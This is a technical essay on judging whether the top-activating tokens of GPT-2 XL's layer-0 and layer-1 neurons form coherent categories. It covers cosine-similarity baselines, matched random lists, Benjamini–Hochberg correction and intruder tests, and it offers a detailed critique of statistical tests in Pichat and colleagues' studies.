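*Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) traces the common component to Adam, the algorithm that most language models use to update their weights during training. With plain gradient descent, the updates to all the token embeddings add up to zero at every step, so their average doesn't move. Adam rescales each token's updates based on the recent size of its gradients, which depends on how common the token is. The updates then no longer cancel, and the average drifts away from zero. The extent of this drift varies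 between models. *Representational Capacity* (2026) reports that the cosines in many trained models are close to zero, with a slight shift to the positive side.

Luisto's figures don't cover GPT-2 XL, the model behind most of the lists discussed here, and the baseline in that model may be lower than in the smaller versions. In Pichat and colleagues' data, the lowest cosine among the 99 adjacent pairs of an average layer-0 neuron is 0.06. In GPT-2 small, a cosine of 0.06 would be almost four standard deviations below the mean, so a sample of 99 pairs would hardly ever include one that low. GPT-2 XL's cosines must therefore be lower on average or more spread out, unless top tokens are unusual in this respect. The model's weights are public, so anyone can measure the baseline in seconds by sampling random pairs.

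One way to remove the common component is to subtract **μ** from every embedding before computing cosines. For tokens whose embeddings have typical length, this changes a cosine *c* to (*c* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). With *b* = 0.27, a value of 0.60 becomes 0.45, one of 0.38 becomes 0.15, and the average for unrelated tokens becomes 0. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) did a similar subtraction on activations in layer 29 of GPT-2 XL, rather than on embeddings. They averaged the activations over fantasy stories, science fiction and sports stories, and found that the same five tokens were closest to all three averages: *unthinkable, enormous, massive, immense* and *fateful*. After they subtracted the mean activation over general text, the closest tokens included *enchanted*, *mystical* and *magical* for fantasy, and *victorious*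 and *triumph* for sports.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found another problem with cosines between context-dependent activations like these. In models such as GPT-2, as few as one to three dimensions can dominate the cosine, so it may reflect little of the rest of the vector.

### Building the baseline

Subtracting the mean is not enough, because some kinds of token also resemble one another for reasons unrelated to meaning. Rare tokens may have similar embeddings because training rarely updated them for their own sake, and word fragments may resemble each other because something must always follow them. A neuron whose list is full of rare fragments could then beat a baseline of ordinary tokens without responding to any category. The random lists should have the same make-up as the real one:

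1. For each token on the neuron's list, record its frequency band, whether it starts with a space, how it is capitalised, and whether it is a complete word or a fragment.
2. Replace each token with a random one that has the same properties, without using any token twice.
3. Score the new list in exactly the same way as the original, including any merging of variants.
4. Repeat this several thousand times to get the distribution of scores for matched random lists.
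5. Count the random lists that score at least as high as the neuron's list. If there are *r* of them among *N*, the p-value is (*r* + 1)/(*N* + 1).

For instance, if 24 of 9,999 random lists reach the neuron's score, the p-value is 0.0025. An ordinary t-test on the 4,950 cosines would greatly overstate the evidence, because it assumes the cosines are independent when they come from only 100 tokens. The random lists have the same dependence between pairs, so the spread of their scores accounts for it.

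When the random lists are matched to the top tokens on a property, that property no longer counts towards coherence. For example, layer 0, neuron 0 has *Memphis*, *Mick*, *Monroe* and *Munich* among its top tokens. If the random lists match only their frequency and capitalization, the shared first letter can contribute to a significant result. Matching first letters as well tests whether the tokens have anything else in common. Using several increasingly strict baselines can therefore show how the tokens are related.

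Lim and Lauw (2023), in *Disentangling Transformer Language Models as Superposed Topic Models*, show how much apparent structure a random list can contain. They studied the tokens that units in GPT-2 promote in the output, not the ones that activate them. Each unit gave them a pool of several hundred words, which they searched for topics, meaning groups of ten words that often occur together in Wikipedia. Their measure of co-occurrence for two words is normalised pointwise mutual information,

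NPMI = log[P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))] / −log P(x, y),

which is 0 if the words occur independently and 1 if they only ever occur together. Two words that each appear in 1% of passages and appear together in 0.1% have an NPMI of 1/3.

Lim and Lauw put 50,000 random pools through the same procedure. A random pool yielded 5.77 topics on average, because several hundred words can form a huge number of groups of ten, and the search selects the best. The tokens that GPT-2's units promote yielded between 5.7 and 10.9 topics on average, depending on the model size and the method. The difference was clearer in the quality of the best topic, which had a mean NPMI of 0.145 for random pools and 0.20 to 0.23 for promoted tokens. Since random pools also yield about six topics, finding six readable topics in a neuron is not good evidence that it represents six things.

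Random tokens are still a lenient baseline for layer 0. A neuron there responds to tokens whose embeddings point along its input weights, so its top tokens would share a component even if the weights were random. Suppose the mean-subtracted embeddings vary equally in *d* independent directions. The top 100 of 50,257 tokens then lie on average 3.2 standard deviations out in the direction of the weights, which raises the cosine between any two of them by roughly 3.2²/*d*, or 10/*d*. With *d* = 1,600 the increase is a negligible 0.006, but if most of the variation lies in 100 directions, it is about 0.1. A stricter baseline would use the top tokens of artificial neurons with random input weights. If a real neuron's top tokens are no more similar to each other than theirs, the similarity comes from the arrangement of the embeddings and is not evidence of what the neuron learned.

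### Correcting for 12,800 tests

If none of the 12,800 neurons in layers 0 and 1 had a coherent list of top tokens, about 5% of them, or 640, would still have a p-value below 0.05. Treating those neurons as coherent would mistake chance for a real pattern. Browsing through many lists and presenting the best-looking one leads to the same error, even without a p-value.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a neuron needs a p-value below 0.0000039. This keeps the probability of even one false positive below 5%, but reaching such a p-value requires about 256,000 random lists per neuron. The correction is also stricter than necessary for estimating how many neurons are coherent, because a few errors barely affect that estimate.

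The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected proportion of false positives among the neurons declared coherent to 5%. It sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is at most 0.05 × *k*/12,800. The first *k* neurons count as coherent. For example, if 3,000 neurons have p-values below 0.01, they all count as coherent, because the threshold at *k* = 3,000 is 0.0117. Chance alone would produce at most about 128 p-values below 0.01. With 9,999 random lists, the lowest possible p-value is 0.0001, which is low enough for a neuron to count as coherent if at least 26 neurons reach it. The 5% limit is guaranteed if the tests are independent or positively related, which is probably close enough to true for neurons, some of which are near duplicates.

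A statistically significant difference can still be very small. With 100 tokens, a list's similarity may reliably exceed its baseline by only 0.02, which no one reading the list would notice. Studies should therefore report the size of the gap along with the p-value.

### What one average can hide

An average cosine doesn't show whether all the tokens are somewhat related or some are closely related and others not at all. Suppose a list consists of several groups, with an average cosine of *w* within groups and *b* between them. If group *g* contains a share p_g of the tokens, two randomly chosen tokens both belong to it with probability p_g². The probability that they belong to the same group, whichever it is, is S = Σ p_g². So

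mean cosine = S·w + (1 − S)·b.

(This ignores a small correction, since one can't choose the same token twice.) The table uses the invented values w = 0.60 and b = 0.27.

| Make-up of the list | S | Mean cosine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One group | 1 | 0.60 |
| Two equal groups | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Three equal groups | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| One group with 58% of the tokens, the rest unrelated | 0.33 | 0.38 |
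| Five equal groups | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| All tokens unrelated | 0 | 0.27 |

A neuron whose top tokens form three perfectly clear groups scores 0.38, a little over half the score of a neuron with one such group. A neuron with one large category and a lot of noise also scores 0.38. Telling the three-group neuron from the noisy one requires dividing the list of top tokens into groups.

The interpretation also depends on *b*, the average cosine between random tokens. Solving the formula for S gives S = (mean cosine − b)/(w − b). For a mean of 0.38 and w = 0.60, S is 0.33 if *b* is 0.27. If *b* is 0.10, S is 0.56, slightly more than one would expect from a list with two equal groups. If *b* is also 0.38, S is 0 and the list shows no coherence. Pichat and colleagues report an average of 0.38 for adjacent pairs in layer 0 but give no figure for random tokens, so their result is compatible with any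 of these cases.

### What cosine misses in neuron 16

Even with a good baseline, cosine similarity can be low for tokens that a reader immediately sees are related. Pichat and colleagues defined a semantic break as an adjacent pair of tokens with an exceptionally low cosine for that neuron. Neurons in layer 0 average 0.15 breaks, but neuron 16 has ten. Its breaks include *delet* and *listens*, *behaves* and *adop*, *interven* and *opens*, and *convin* and *begins*, all of which can be read as verbs or parts of verbs.

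These are the verbs and verb beginnings that made neuron 16 look like a verb detector, so the pairs that are supposed to mark breaks in the category share a grammatical class. Nine of the ten pairs contain a complete verb and a cut-off one. Pichat and colleagues don't interpret the pairs this way, and this interpretation rests on the few tokens they print. One could test it by checking whether neuron 16 also responds to fragments such as *kinderg* and *autobi*, which begin nouns. If it does, it may respond to cut-off words in general rather than to verbs.

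The low cosines probably reflect how GPT-2 uses these tokens. The model has to predict a new word after *opens* but finish the current one after *interven*, so it makes sense for their embeddings to differ even though both tokens are verbs or parts of verbs.

The number of breaks may also be misleading. Pichat and colleagues identified breaks as outliers using the interquartile range, which is the distance between the first and third quartiles. The usual rule flags a value if it is more than 1.5 times this range below the first quartile. An average layer-0 neuron has quartiles of 0.27 and 0.48, so the cut-off is −0.045, and even the lowest pair has a cosine above that. A neuron can have ten outliers only if the middle half of its cosines lies in a much narrower range or at a higher level. Neuron 16 probably has so many apparent breaks because the rest of its list is unusually uniform.

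A more suitable score for such a neuron is the share of tokens on its list that are verb forms or the beginnings of verbs. This score can be compared with chance using matched random lists, just as cosine similarity can.

### Blind judging

No single formula covers every relation that tokens can have. An alternative is to ask people, or a language model, whether the tokens belong together. An intruder test does this in a way that keeps judges from seeing patterns just because they expect to. The judge sees five of the neuron's top tokens and one token from elsewhere, in random order, and has to pick out the odd one. Someone who guesses has a one in six chance of being right. Over 20 trials, a guesser gets 3.3 right on average and seven or more only 3.7% of the time, so seven correct answers are reasonable evidence that the top tokens have something in common.

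In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trace the idea to a 2009 study of topic models by Chang and colleagues, and adapt it to features that a second network learned from the activations of SmolLM2, a small language model. Judges saw four short excerpts on which a feature was active and one, the intruder, on which it was inactive, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They used excerpts because many of the features respond to several tokens in a passage. Across 56 features, humans picked the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% when the excerpts came from the highest tenth of activations. The humans were Paulo and Belrose themselves, so people without their experience might do worse.

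The accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, correlated with theirs at 0.84 across features. A score that uses a small sentence-embedding model to measure whether the active excerpts lie close together reached only 0.48. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the embedding model attended to the whole excerpt instead of the tokens that activate the feature. Comparing single tokens would avoid that problem, but the lower correlation is still a reason not to rely on cosine similarity alone.

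Intruder tests can go wrong if the intruder differs from the other items in some superficial way. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes this problem for a model of protein structure. Each trial contained five stretches of a protein's amino-acid chain, and the language-model judge was right in 34% of the trials. A simple rule that used only the identity of the marked amino acids did better. It was right in 37% of the trials where the position of the marks did not reveal the intruder. In 5.8% of the trials, the feature was also active somewhere in the supposed intruder, so the question had no correct answer.

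For GPT-2's neurons, the intruder should match the other five tokens in frequency, capitalization, leading space and whether they are whole words, and the experimenter should check that it doesn't activate the neuron. It also helps to try a few simple rules on the same trials, such as choosing the shortest token or the one with a different first letter. If a rule finds the intruder as often as the judge does, the judge may have relied only on spelling.

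A neuron whose top tokens fall into three obvious groups may also score little better than chance on this test. If the groups are equal in size, five randomly chosen tokens all come from the same group in only 1.2% of trials. In 74% of trials, at least one of the five is the only member of its group, and the judge cannot tell it from the intruder. A low score shows that the list has no single common theme, but the list may still have several.

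One can also show a language model the entire list and ask whether the tokens form a category and what it is. Language models can find a theme in almost anything, so the model should also receive matched random lists, unlabelled and mixed in with the real ones. Suppose it finds a category in 70% of the neurons' lists and 40% of the random ones. If it recognises every coherent list and finds a category in 40% of the incoherent ones, the true proportion of coherent lists is (0.70 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40), or 50%, rather than the 70% one would have estimated without the random lists.

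## What measurements on 12,800 GPT-2 XL neurons found

Pichat and colleagues published three studies between October 2024 and March 2025 that cover all 12,800 neurons in layers 0 and 1 of GPT-2 XL. All three use each neuron's top 100 tokens. None compares them with randomly chosen tokens, so the studies can't show directly whether the lists are more coherent than chance. They show how similarity varies within a list, and their figures allow a rough estimate of the random baseline.

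Some psychologists think that people assign a thing to a category because it resembles the category's typical members. Others reply that similarity depends too much on context to decide membership. Pichat and colleagues drew on this dispute to ask whether similarity determines which tokens belong to a neuron's category. They measured membership by average activation, and similarity mainly by the cosine between GPT-2 XL's token embeddings.

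### Neighbours in the ranking

The October 2024 study covers the 99 pairs of adjacent tokens in each neuron's ranking by activation. Its figures are averages over the 6,400 neurons in each layer.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean cosine of neighbours | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| First and third quartile | 0.27, 0.48 | 0.31, 0.51 |
| Lowest and highest pair | 0.06, 0.82 | 0.10, 0.87 |
| Pairs with equal activation (to two decimals) | 47 | 35 |
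| Mean cosine of those pairs | 0.375 | 0.406 |
| Very dissimilar pairs | 5.1% | 5.2% |

Pichat and colleagues concluded that closeness in activation and closeness in meaning are largely independent. They call the very dissimilar neighbours a "categorical discontinuity" and the low similarity of equally activated tokens a "categorical inhomogeneity". They think a neuron's category combines several sub-categories, and two tokens can reach the same activation by belonging to different ones. The conclusion may well be right, but most of the tests they offer for it would have given the same result however the neurons behaved.

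To show that 0.38 and 0.42 are low, they counted the neurons whose mean cosine is below 0.5 and tested whether the share of such neurons differs from 50%. But 0.5 is just the midpoint between 0 and 1 and has no special meaning for these embeddings. Unrelated tokens average 0.27 in GPT-2 small, and a list of three perfectly clear groups can average 0.38, so most neurons could fall below 0.5 even if their tokens were closely related. There is also no reason to expect half of the neurons to fall on each side of 0.5.

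The test for very dissimilar pairs has a different problem. A pair counts as very dissimilar if its cosine is in the lowest tenth of the neuron's range, which is below 0.14 for an average layer-0 neuron. Pichat and colleagues reasoned that if similarity followed activation, almost no pairs would qualify, which they took to mean 1%. They found significantly more. But the pair with the lowest cosine always qualifies, and one pair out of 99 is 1%, so no neuron could have scored below the reference value. About three of the 99 pairs would qualify if a neuron's cosines followed a normal distribution, and about eleven would if they were spread evenly over the range. Even if every pair had a cosine between 0.7 and 0.9, some would count as "very dissimilar". The 5% therefore reflects the shape of the distribution and is not evidence of breaks in a category.

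The calculation also mixes up pairs and neurons. The reported χ² statistic for layer 0 is 1,064, which corresponds to 324 neurons out of 6,400 when 64 are expected. That is 5.06% of the neurons, but the 5.06% is an average share of pairs within a neuron. Pichat and colleagues also ran the Grubbs test, which detects outliers in normally distributed data. It found only 0.007 unusually low pairs per neuron in layer 0. They acknowledge that this doesn't support their hypothesis, but they consider the test unreliable because many neurons' cosines are not normally distributed.

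Many of the printed pairs with low cosine similarity contain word fragments, as in neuron 16. The token list for neuron 2 in layer 1 includes *management*, *coach*, *captain*, *chef*, *mayors* and *planners*, so the neuron seems to respond to people in charge and what they do. Six of its nine very dissimilar pairs contain a fragment, including *coun*/*Management*, *Coun*/*planning* and *padd*/*commander*. If *coun* is the beginning of *council* or *councillor*, it fits the theme well despite its low cosine similarity with *Management*.

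### Tokens with equal activation

If similarity followed activation closely, tokens with the same activation should be among the most similar on the list. Pichat and colleagues tested this in two ways.

In one test, the researchers measured how far the cosines of each neuron's equally activated pairs fell below the highest cosine on its list. The average difference was 0.444 in layer 0 and 0.462 in layer 1. But any pair of neighbours is about this far from the maximum, since the maximum is about 0.82 and the cosine between neighbours is about 0.38. The researchers then counted the neurons whose average difference exceeded the first quartile of the cosines, and compared the result with a 25% to 75% split, which they chose because the threshold was a quartile.

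A quartile splits the cosines of one neuron in these proportions, but it doesn't determine the share of neurons in which the distance, a difference between two cosines, exceeds it. The two quantities aren't comparable, because adding 0.2 to every cosine would raise the first quartile by 0.2 and leave the distance unchanged. This is why the result depends so strongly on the choice of embeddings. For the same neurons and tokens, the distance exceeds the first quartile in 81% of layer-0 neurons with GPT-2 XL's embeddings, but in 3%, 9% and 15% with the three sentence-embedding models, whose cosines are all higher.

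The other test compares the average cosine of a neuron's equally activated pairs with the third quartile of all its neighbouring pairs. The average was lower in 100% of neurons in both layers, and significantly lower in 99.7% of them in layer 0 and 95.7% in layer 1. This seems overwhelming, but a random selection of pairs would give the same result. In an average layer-0 neuron, the cosines have a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.16. The standard error for the average of 47 pairs is therefore

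0.16 / √47 ≈ 0.023.

The third quartile is 0.48, more than four standard errors above the mean, so 47 pairs picked at random would average significantly less than the third quartile in nearly every neuron. Layer 1 has only 35 equally activated pairs, so the standard error is 0.027 and the third quartile is about three and a half standard errors above the mean. We would therefore expect slightly fewer significant results there, as Pichat and colleagues found.

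It is more useful to compare neighbours with other pairs of tokens on the same list. In *Intra-neuronal attention within language models*, Pichat, Pogrund and colleagues (2025) compute the cosines for all 4,950 pairs of a neuron's tokens. Their results imply a third quartile of 0.475 in layer 0 and 0.499 in layer 1, close to the 0.48 and 0.51 for neighbours. They also divide each list into quarters by activation. Two tokens from the same quarter have an average cosine of 0.365 in layer 0 and 0.395 in layer 1, about 0.02 below the average for neighbours.

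Variants of one word, such as *Me* with and without a leading space, could account for most of this difference. Replacing three of 99 ordinary pairs with pairs that have a cosine of 0.9 would raise the mean cosine by 0.016. Apart from such variants, then, two top tokens with similar activations are hardly more likely than any other two to have similar embeddings. Pichat and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds up, although their own tests don't establish it.

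But this independence is no evidence against coherent categories. If all 100 tokens on a list were drinks, and the neuron's activation varied among them independently of the type of drink, neighbours on the list would be no more alike than any other two drinks. Neighbours would also be no more alike than other pairs if the 100 tokens were unrelated.

### Similarity rises toward the top of the list

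In a second study on the same data, Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, examined whether neighbours become more similar as activation increases. They plotted the average cosine against the rank of the pair, starting with the least activated tokens, and found an increase they call "categorical convergence". The cosine rises very slowly over the first 40 ranks, faster up to rank 80, and steeply after that, to a maximum of 0.48 in layer 0 and 0.55 in layer 1.

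For each neuron, they then compared the 21 pairs with the lowest activations to the 21 with the highest. They also computed Spearman's rank correlation between activation and cosine over all pairs.

| | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean cosine, 21 lowest pairs | 0.364 | 0.393 |
| Mean cosine, 21 highest pairs | 0.417 | 0.459 |
| Neurons whose highest pairs are more similar | 76% | 82% |
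| Neurons with a significant difference | 30% | 37% |
| Average size of Cliff's delta | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Mean rank correlation | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Neurons with a significant rank correlation | 33% | 40% |

Cliff's delta is the probability that a random pair from the top group is more similar than one from the bottom group, minus the probability of the reverse. A value of 0.17 means that the more activated pair is more similar about 58.5% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The paper's values are negative because it subtracts in the opposite order. The effect is small in a typical neuron. It looks larger in the graph because each point averages one pair from each of 6,400 neurons and has a standard error of only about 0.002, while individual pairs within a neuron have a standard deviation of 0.16.

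Low cosines likewise become rarer as activation rises. In layer 0, 28% of the very dissimilar pairs are in the least activated quarter of the list and 19% are in the most activated quarter. Activations are more crowded toward the bottom of a list, so more ties occur there, where similarity is lower. This probably explains why equally activated pairs have slightly lower cosines than neighbours in general.

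Fewer than 40% of neurons show a significant difference, but the others may have one that the test missed. With 21 pairs in each group, Cliff's delta has to exceed about 0.35 to be significant, and a neuron with a true value of 0.17 would reach this only about 15% of the time. Since 30% of layer-0 neurons reached it, the effect probably varies a good deal, and some neurons must have a stronger one than the average suggests. In about a quarter of layer-0 neurons, the least activated pairs were at least as similar as the most activated ones, partly by chance and perhaps partly because the relationship is reversed in some of them.

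The 30% may be somewhat too high, because the significance test assumes that the pairs are independent. Every token except the first and last belongs to two pairs, so one unusual fragment can lower two cosines. In layer 1, neuron 2, *padd* is in two of the very dissimilar pairs, one with *logistics* and one with *commander*. If neighbouring cosines had a correlation of 0.2, the test would produce false positives in about 10% of neurons instead of 5%, which is still far below 30%.

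The consistency across neurons is stronger evidence than the results for individual neurons. If there were no effect on average, the top pairs should be more similar in about half of the neurons. An even split is a sensible reference here, unlike in the October study. The 6,400 neurons in a layer aren't fully independent, since they share a vocabulary and some are near duplicates. But even if they were only as informative as 100 independent neurons, a share of 76% would be more than five standard errors above 50%.

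The cosines increase with all four embedding models. The increases are smaller with the three sentence-embedding models, between 0.031 and 0.035 in layer 0 and 0.043 or 0.044 in layer 1, but their cosines vary less to begin with, and Cliff's delta is between 0.19 and 0.21 in every case. The rise is therefore not peculiar to GPT-2 XL's embeddings. However, the four results don't count as four replications, because they use the same tokens and activations, and all four models will give high cosines to variants of the same word.

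Those variants could considerably distort the comparison of 21 pairs. If two more variant pairs, each with a cosine of 0.9, happened to be neighbours at the top of the list than at the bottom, that alone would raise the top group's average by 0.05, nearly the entire difference in layer 0. It would affect Cliff's delta less, adding about 0.10, because a rank-based measure ignores how extreme a value is. In layer 1, neuron 2, *Management* and *management* are neighbours close to the top.

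Pichat and colleagues explain convergence by the way a neuron adds up its inputs. A token with a moderate activation may belong to only one of the neuron's sub-categories, while a token with a very high activation probably belongs to several. Few kinds of token belong to several, so the most activated tokens resemble each other. They would then be something like the prototypes in Rosch's theory of categories. Pichat and colleagues trace the sub-categories to neurons in the preceding layer, so the explanation can't apply directly to layer 0, which has no neurons before it. Their measurements don't test the explanation, because they don't show why a token has a high activation.

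### Do groups of tokens occupy separate ranges of activation?

In the March 2025 paper, Pichat and colleagues introduce a stronger idea, "intra-neuronal attention", which is that different parts of a neuron's category might produce different levels of activation. For example, a neuron that responds to both countries and drinks might have activations between 2 and 3 for countries and between 1 and 2 for drinks. Later layers could then use the activation to distinguish countries from drinks. The term is unrelated to a transformer's attention heads.

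They tested this in both directions. Starting from meaning, they divided each neuron's 100 tokens into five groups with similar embeddings and compared the groups' activations. They formed the groups with Ward's method, a type of hierarchical clustering that repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the variance within groups. They kept only neurons whose groups all had at least six tokens, which left 2,194 in layer 0 and 2,192 in layer 1, about a third of each layer. They then repeated the comparison with groups that GPT-4o had formed from the same kind of list.

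| | Layer 0, embeddings | Layer 1, embeddings | Layer 0, GPT-4o | Layer 1, GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons tested | 2,194 | 2,192 | 2,316 | 1,942 |
| Groups differ significantly in activation | 21% | 31% | 18% | 30% |
| Mean activation, lowest group | 1.71 | 1.83 | 1.74 | 1.81 |
| Mean activation, highest group | 1.95 | 2.35 | 2.02 | 2.40 |
| Difference in standard deviations | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.09 |

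The differences in the last row, which Pichat and colleagues describe as strong, are partly an effect of the numbering. The groups were numbered in order of mean activation after the clustering, so the fifth group always has a higher average than the first. If 100 tokens were divided at random into five groups of 20, the highest group average would exceed the lowest by about 0.52 standard deviations. The gap would be larger with groups of unequal size, because the averages of small groups vary more.

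Pichat and colleagues also note that the gap between the fourth and fifth groups is larger than the one between the first and second. They take this as a sign that the neuron separates categories only at high activations. But random groups would tend to show the same pattern if the activations on a list have a long upper tail, because a few very high values can raise the average of whichever group contains them.

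The second row is sounder evidence because it comes from the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks tokens by activation, compares the ranks across all five groups, and doesn't depend on how the groups are numbered. If the groups had nothing to do with activation, about 5% of neurons would have a significant result, compared with the 18% to 31% observed. So some neurons do respond more strongly to one kind of token than another, but in most of the neurons tested, any such difference is too small to detect with 100 tokens.

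To test whether the groups have separate ranges, Pichat and colleagues took the lowest and highest activation in each GPT-4o group and counted all the tokens on the list that fall in that range. With no overlap, the count would equal the size of the group. On average it was 4.5 to 5.1 times as large, and the difference from no overlap was significant in nearly every neuron. A comparison with random groups is more informative. If 20 tokens are chosen at random from a list of 100, their range contains about 92 tokens on average, which is 4.6 times the size of the group. The observed overlap is therefore about what one would get if the groups had no ranges of their own. The measure is crude, because two stray tokens can stretch a group's range over the whole list, but the result does not support the idea that countries and drinks, for example, have separate bands of activation.

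They also ran the analysis in the other direction, starting from activation. They split each list into quarters of 25 tokens and averaged the cosine similarities of all 300 token pairs within each quarter.

| Quarter of the list | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least activated | 0.349 | 0.375 |
| Second | 0.354 | 0.383 |
| Third | 0.364 | 0.396 |
| Most activated | 0.393 | 0.426 |

In more than 96% of neurons, the average was lower than the third quartile of all pairs on the list. This comparison has the same flaw as the earlier test with equally activated pairs, because a random quarter of the list would almost always average less than the third quartile too.

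The increase from the bottom to the top quarter confirms the convergence found in the November study, and variants of one word are much less likely to explain it. Two extra variant pairs with a cosine of 0.9 would raise the average of 300 pairs by only about 0.004, while the actual increase in layer 0 was 0.045. To produce that whole increase, the top quarter would need about 25 more variant pairs than the bottom quarter.

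Pichat and colleagues also let a clustering algorithm choose the four activation ranges. The average cosine then rises from 0.389 to 0.467 in layer 0 and from 0.444 to 0.501 in layer 1, which they regard as a stronger effect. These figures are hard to reconcile with those for the quarters, because even the second-lowest range in layer 0 averages 0.432, more than the most activated quarter. This may be because some ranges contain very few tokens and the calculation included each token's cosine with itself, which is always 1. The p-values for this analysis are also wrong. For example, they report p = 0.058 for a share of 59.5% of neurons tested against 50%. That would be correct for 100 neurons, but there were 6,400, so p should be practically zero. It seems best to rely on the results for the quarters.

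### Why the top tokens are the most similar

Pichat and colleagues describe the relationship between activation and meaning in the March results as "tenuous" and present only at very high activations. They infer a qualitative threshold in activation, above which the neuron responds to a more uniform set of tokens. A simpler explanation is that similarity between tokens rises smoothly with activation, and the most activated tokens are more widely spaced in activation than the rest.

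The top tokens of a layer 0 neuron share a component along the neuron's input weights. If two of them are each *z* standard deviations above the mean in that direction, their cosine similarity rises by about *z*²/*d*, where *d* is the number of independent directions in which the embeddings vary.

If the 50,257 tokens are normally distributed along the direction of the weights, the four quarters of the top 100, from least to most activated, are on average 2.9, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.6 standard deviations above the mean. The squares of these distances are 8.5, 9.2, 10.1 and 12.6, so most of the increase is between the third and fourth quarters. The following table compares this prediction with the measured increases.

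| Share of the total increase in cosine | Predicted | Layer 0 | Layer 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least activated to second quarter | 15% | 12% | 15% |
| Second to third quarter | 24% | 24% | 25% |
| Third to most activated quarter | 61% | 65% | 60% |

The agreement is close, even in layer 1, where the argument applies less directly because the neurons also receive the output of layer 0. The prediction involves no threshold and is the same for learned and random weights, so the steep rise at the top is not evidence that neurons treat very high activations in a special way. Showing that would also require measuring whether neurons in later layers respond only when the activation is very high, which none of the three studies did.

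The size of the increase could still reflect something the model has learned. An increase of 0.045 requires *d* to be about 90, far below the 1,600 dimensions of the embeddings. This might mean that GPT-2 XL's embeddings vary mostly in a few directions, in which case neurons with random weights would show a similar increase. Or training may have aligned the weights with directions in which the embeddings vary a lot, perhaps because those directions separate categories of tokens. The baseline of artificial neurons with random input weights would distinguish between the two explanations.

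The same model gives a rough estimate of the baseline that the studies lack. If cosine increases linearly with *z*², a line fitted to the four quarters can be extended to *z*² = 0, which corresponds to tokens unrelated to the neuron's weights. This gives about 0.25 for layer 0 and 0.27 for layer 1. The two values should be equal, because the vocabulary is the same, and they are close to the 0.27 that Luisto measured in GPT-2 small. But the line extends far beyond the data, and the assumptions are crude.

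If the estimate is about right, the tokens in a typical list have a cosine similarity 0.11 to 0.13 higher than random tokens do. In the invented example with a cosine of 0.60 within groups, a list of three clear groups would score about that much above chance, and so would a list with one large group and many unrelated tokens. The estimate also depends on using embeddings to measure meaning. Pichat and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with the vectors that each layer receives, which might show that the top tokens are more alike than their embeddings indicate.

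## Dividing a mixed token list into groups and explaining the mixture

Dividing a neuron's top tokens into groups shows whether a low average similarity comes from several clear groups or from noise. Neuron 113 in layer 1 of GPT-2 XL is a good test case because its mixture is easy to see. Pichat and colleagues print 34 of its 100 top tokens, chosen because each has the same average activation as a neighbour in the ranking. Such ties are probably more common lower down the list, but otherwise this choice shouldn't favour any subject. Sorting the 34 tokens by hand gives four groups and some tokens that fit none of them.

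| Group | Tokens | Mean activation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alcohol | *alcohol, alcoholism, drinkers, pubs, whiskey, isky, rye, Rye* | 1.64 |
| Tobacco and drugs | *tobacco, Tobacco, nicotine, narc* | 1.90 |
| Food, mostly sweet | *vanilla, Vanilla, caramel, cocoa, sweets, sweetness, ecake, gluten* | 1.72 |
| Places and nationalities | *Hungary, Croatia, Denmark, Finland, Switzerland, tizerland, Uzbek, Sard* | 2.15 |
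| Left over | *compr, Cinderella, Gentleman, mildly, Presbyter, Vi* | 1.53 |

Some of these placements are guesses. *Isky* is the end of *whisky* and *tizerland* is most of *Switzerland*, but *narc* could begin *narcotics* or *narcissist*, and rye is a grain as well as a whiskey. Someone determined to place every token could even put *Gentleman* with alcohol because of the whiskey Gentleman Jack. It is therefore best for two people to sort the tokens separately, without seeing the activations, and then compare their groups.

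The places have the highest average activation, but the groups overlap. The country *Hungary* averages 1.70, for example, while the drink *whiskey* averages 2.15.

### Could one description cover all the groups?

Airport duty-free shops sell alcohol, tobacco and sweets, and the countries might be on the list as travel destinations, so "duty-free shopping" could cover all four groups. Under the separate labels "alcohol, tobacco, sweets or a European country", the neuron should respond to *rum*, *cigar*, *toffee* and *Norway*. Under "duty-free shopping", it should also respond to *perfume* and *luggage*. If *perfume* activates the neuron about as strongly as *rum* does, that supports the broader description. If it doesn't, the separate labels are better, even though they are less elegant.

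A description can also cover all the groups by being too vague to exclude anything. *Synthetic Categorical Restructuring* (Pichat, Pogrund et al., 2025) associates neuron 1 in layer 1 with "Cultural & social contexts". Its top tokens include *Nicarag*, *Juan*, *goalkeeper*, *relegation*, *Cardiff* and *stint*, but almost any noun could fit that label. A narrower guess is that the neuron responds to people moving between places or clubs, since its list also contains *departing*, *crossings*, *relocation*, *stranded* and *transfers*. This would explain why football and Latin America appear together. If the guess is right, the neuron should respond to *refugee* but not to *penalty*.

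### Clustering the tokens by their embeddings

Sorting by hand isn't practical for thousands of neurons, so researchers use clustering algorithms such as Ward's method. The first choice is how to measure distance. If one scales all embeddings to length 1, then

|**u** − **v**|² = 2(1 − cos(**u**, **v**)),

so ordinary distance and cosine similarity rank pairs of tokens in the same way. Without the scaling, tokens with long embeddings can end up far from everything else for reasons unrelated to meaning. It also helps to subtract the average embedding before the scaling.

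One should also merge variants such as *vanilla* and *Vanilla*, or the algorithm will group those pairs first. Word fragments are a harder problem. Eight of the 34 printed tokens are fragments (*compr, ecake, isky, narc, Presbyter, Sard, tizerland, Vi*), and GPT-2's embeddings may place them closer to one another than to the words they belong to. An algorithm could then group *isky* with *tizerland* rather than with *whiskey*, and leave *Switzerland* in a third group.

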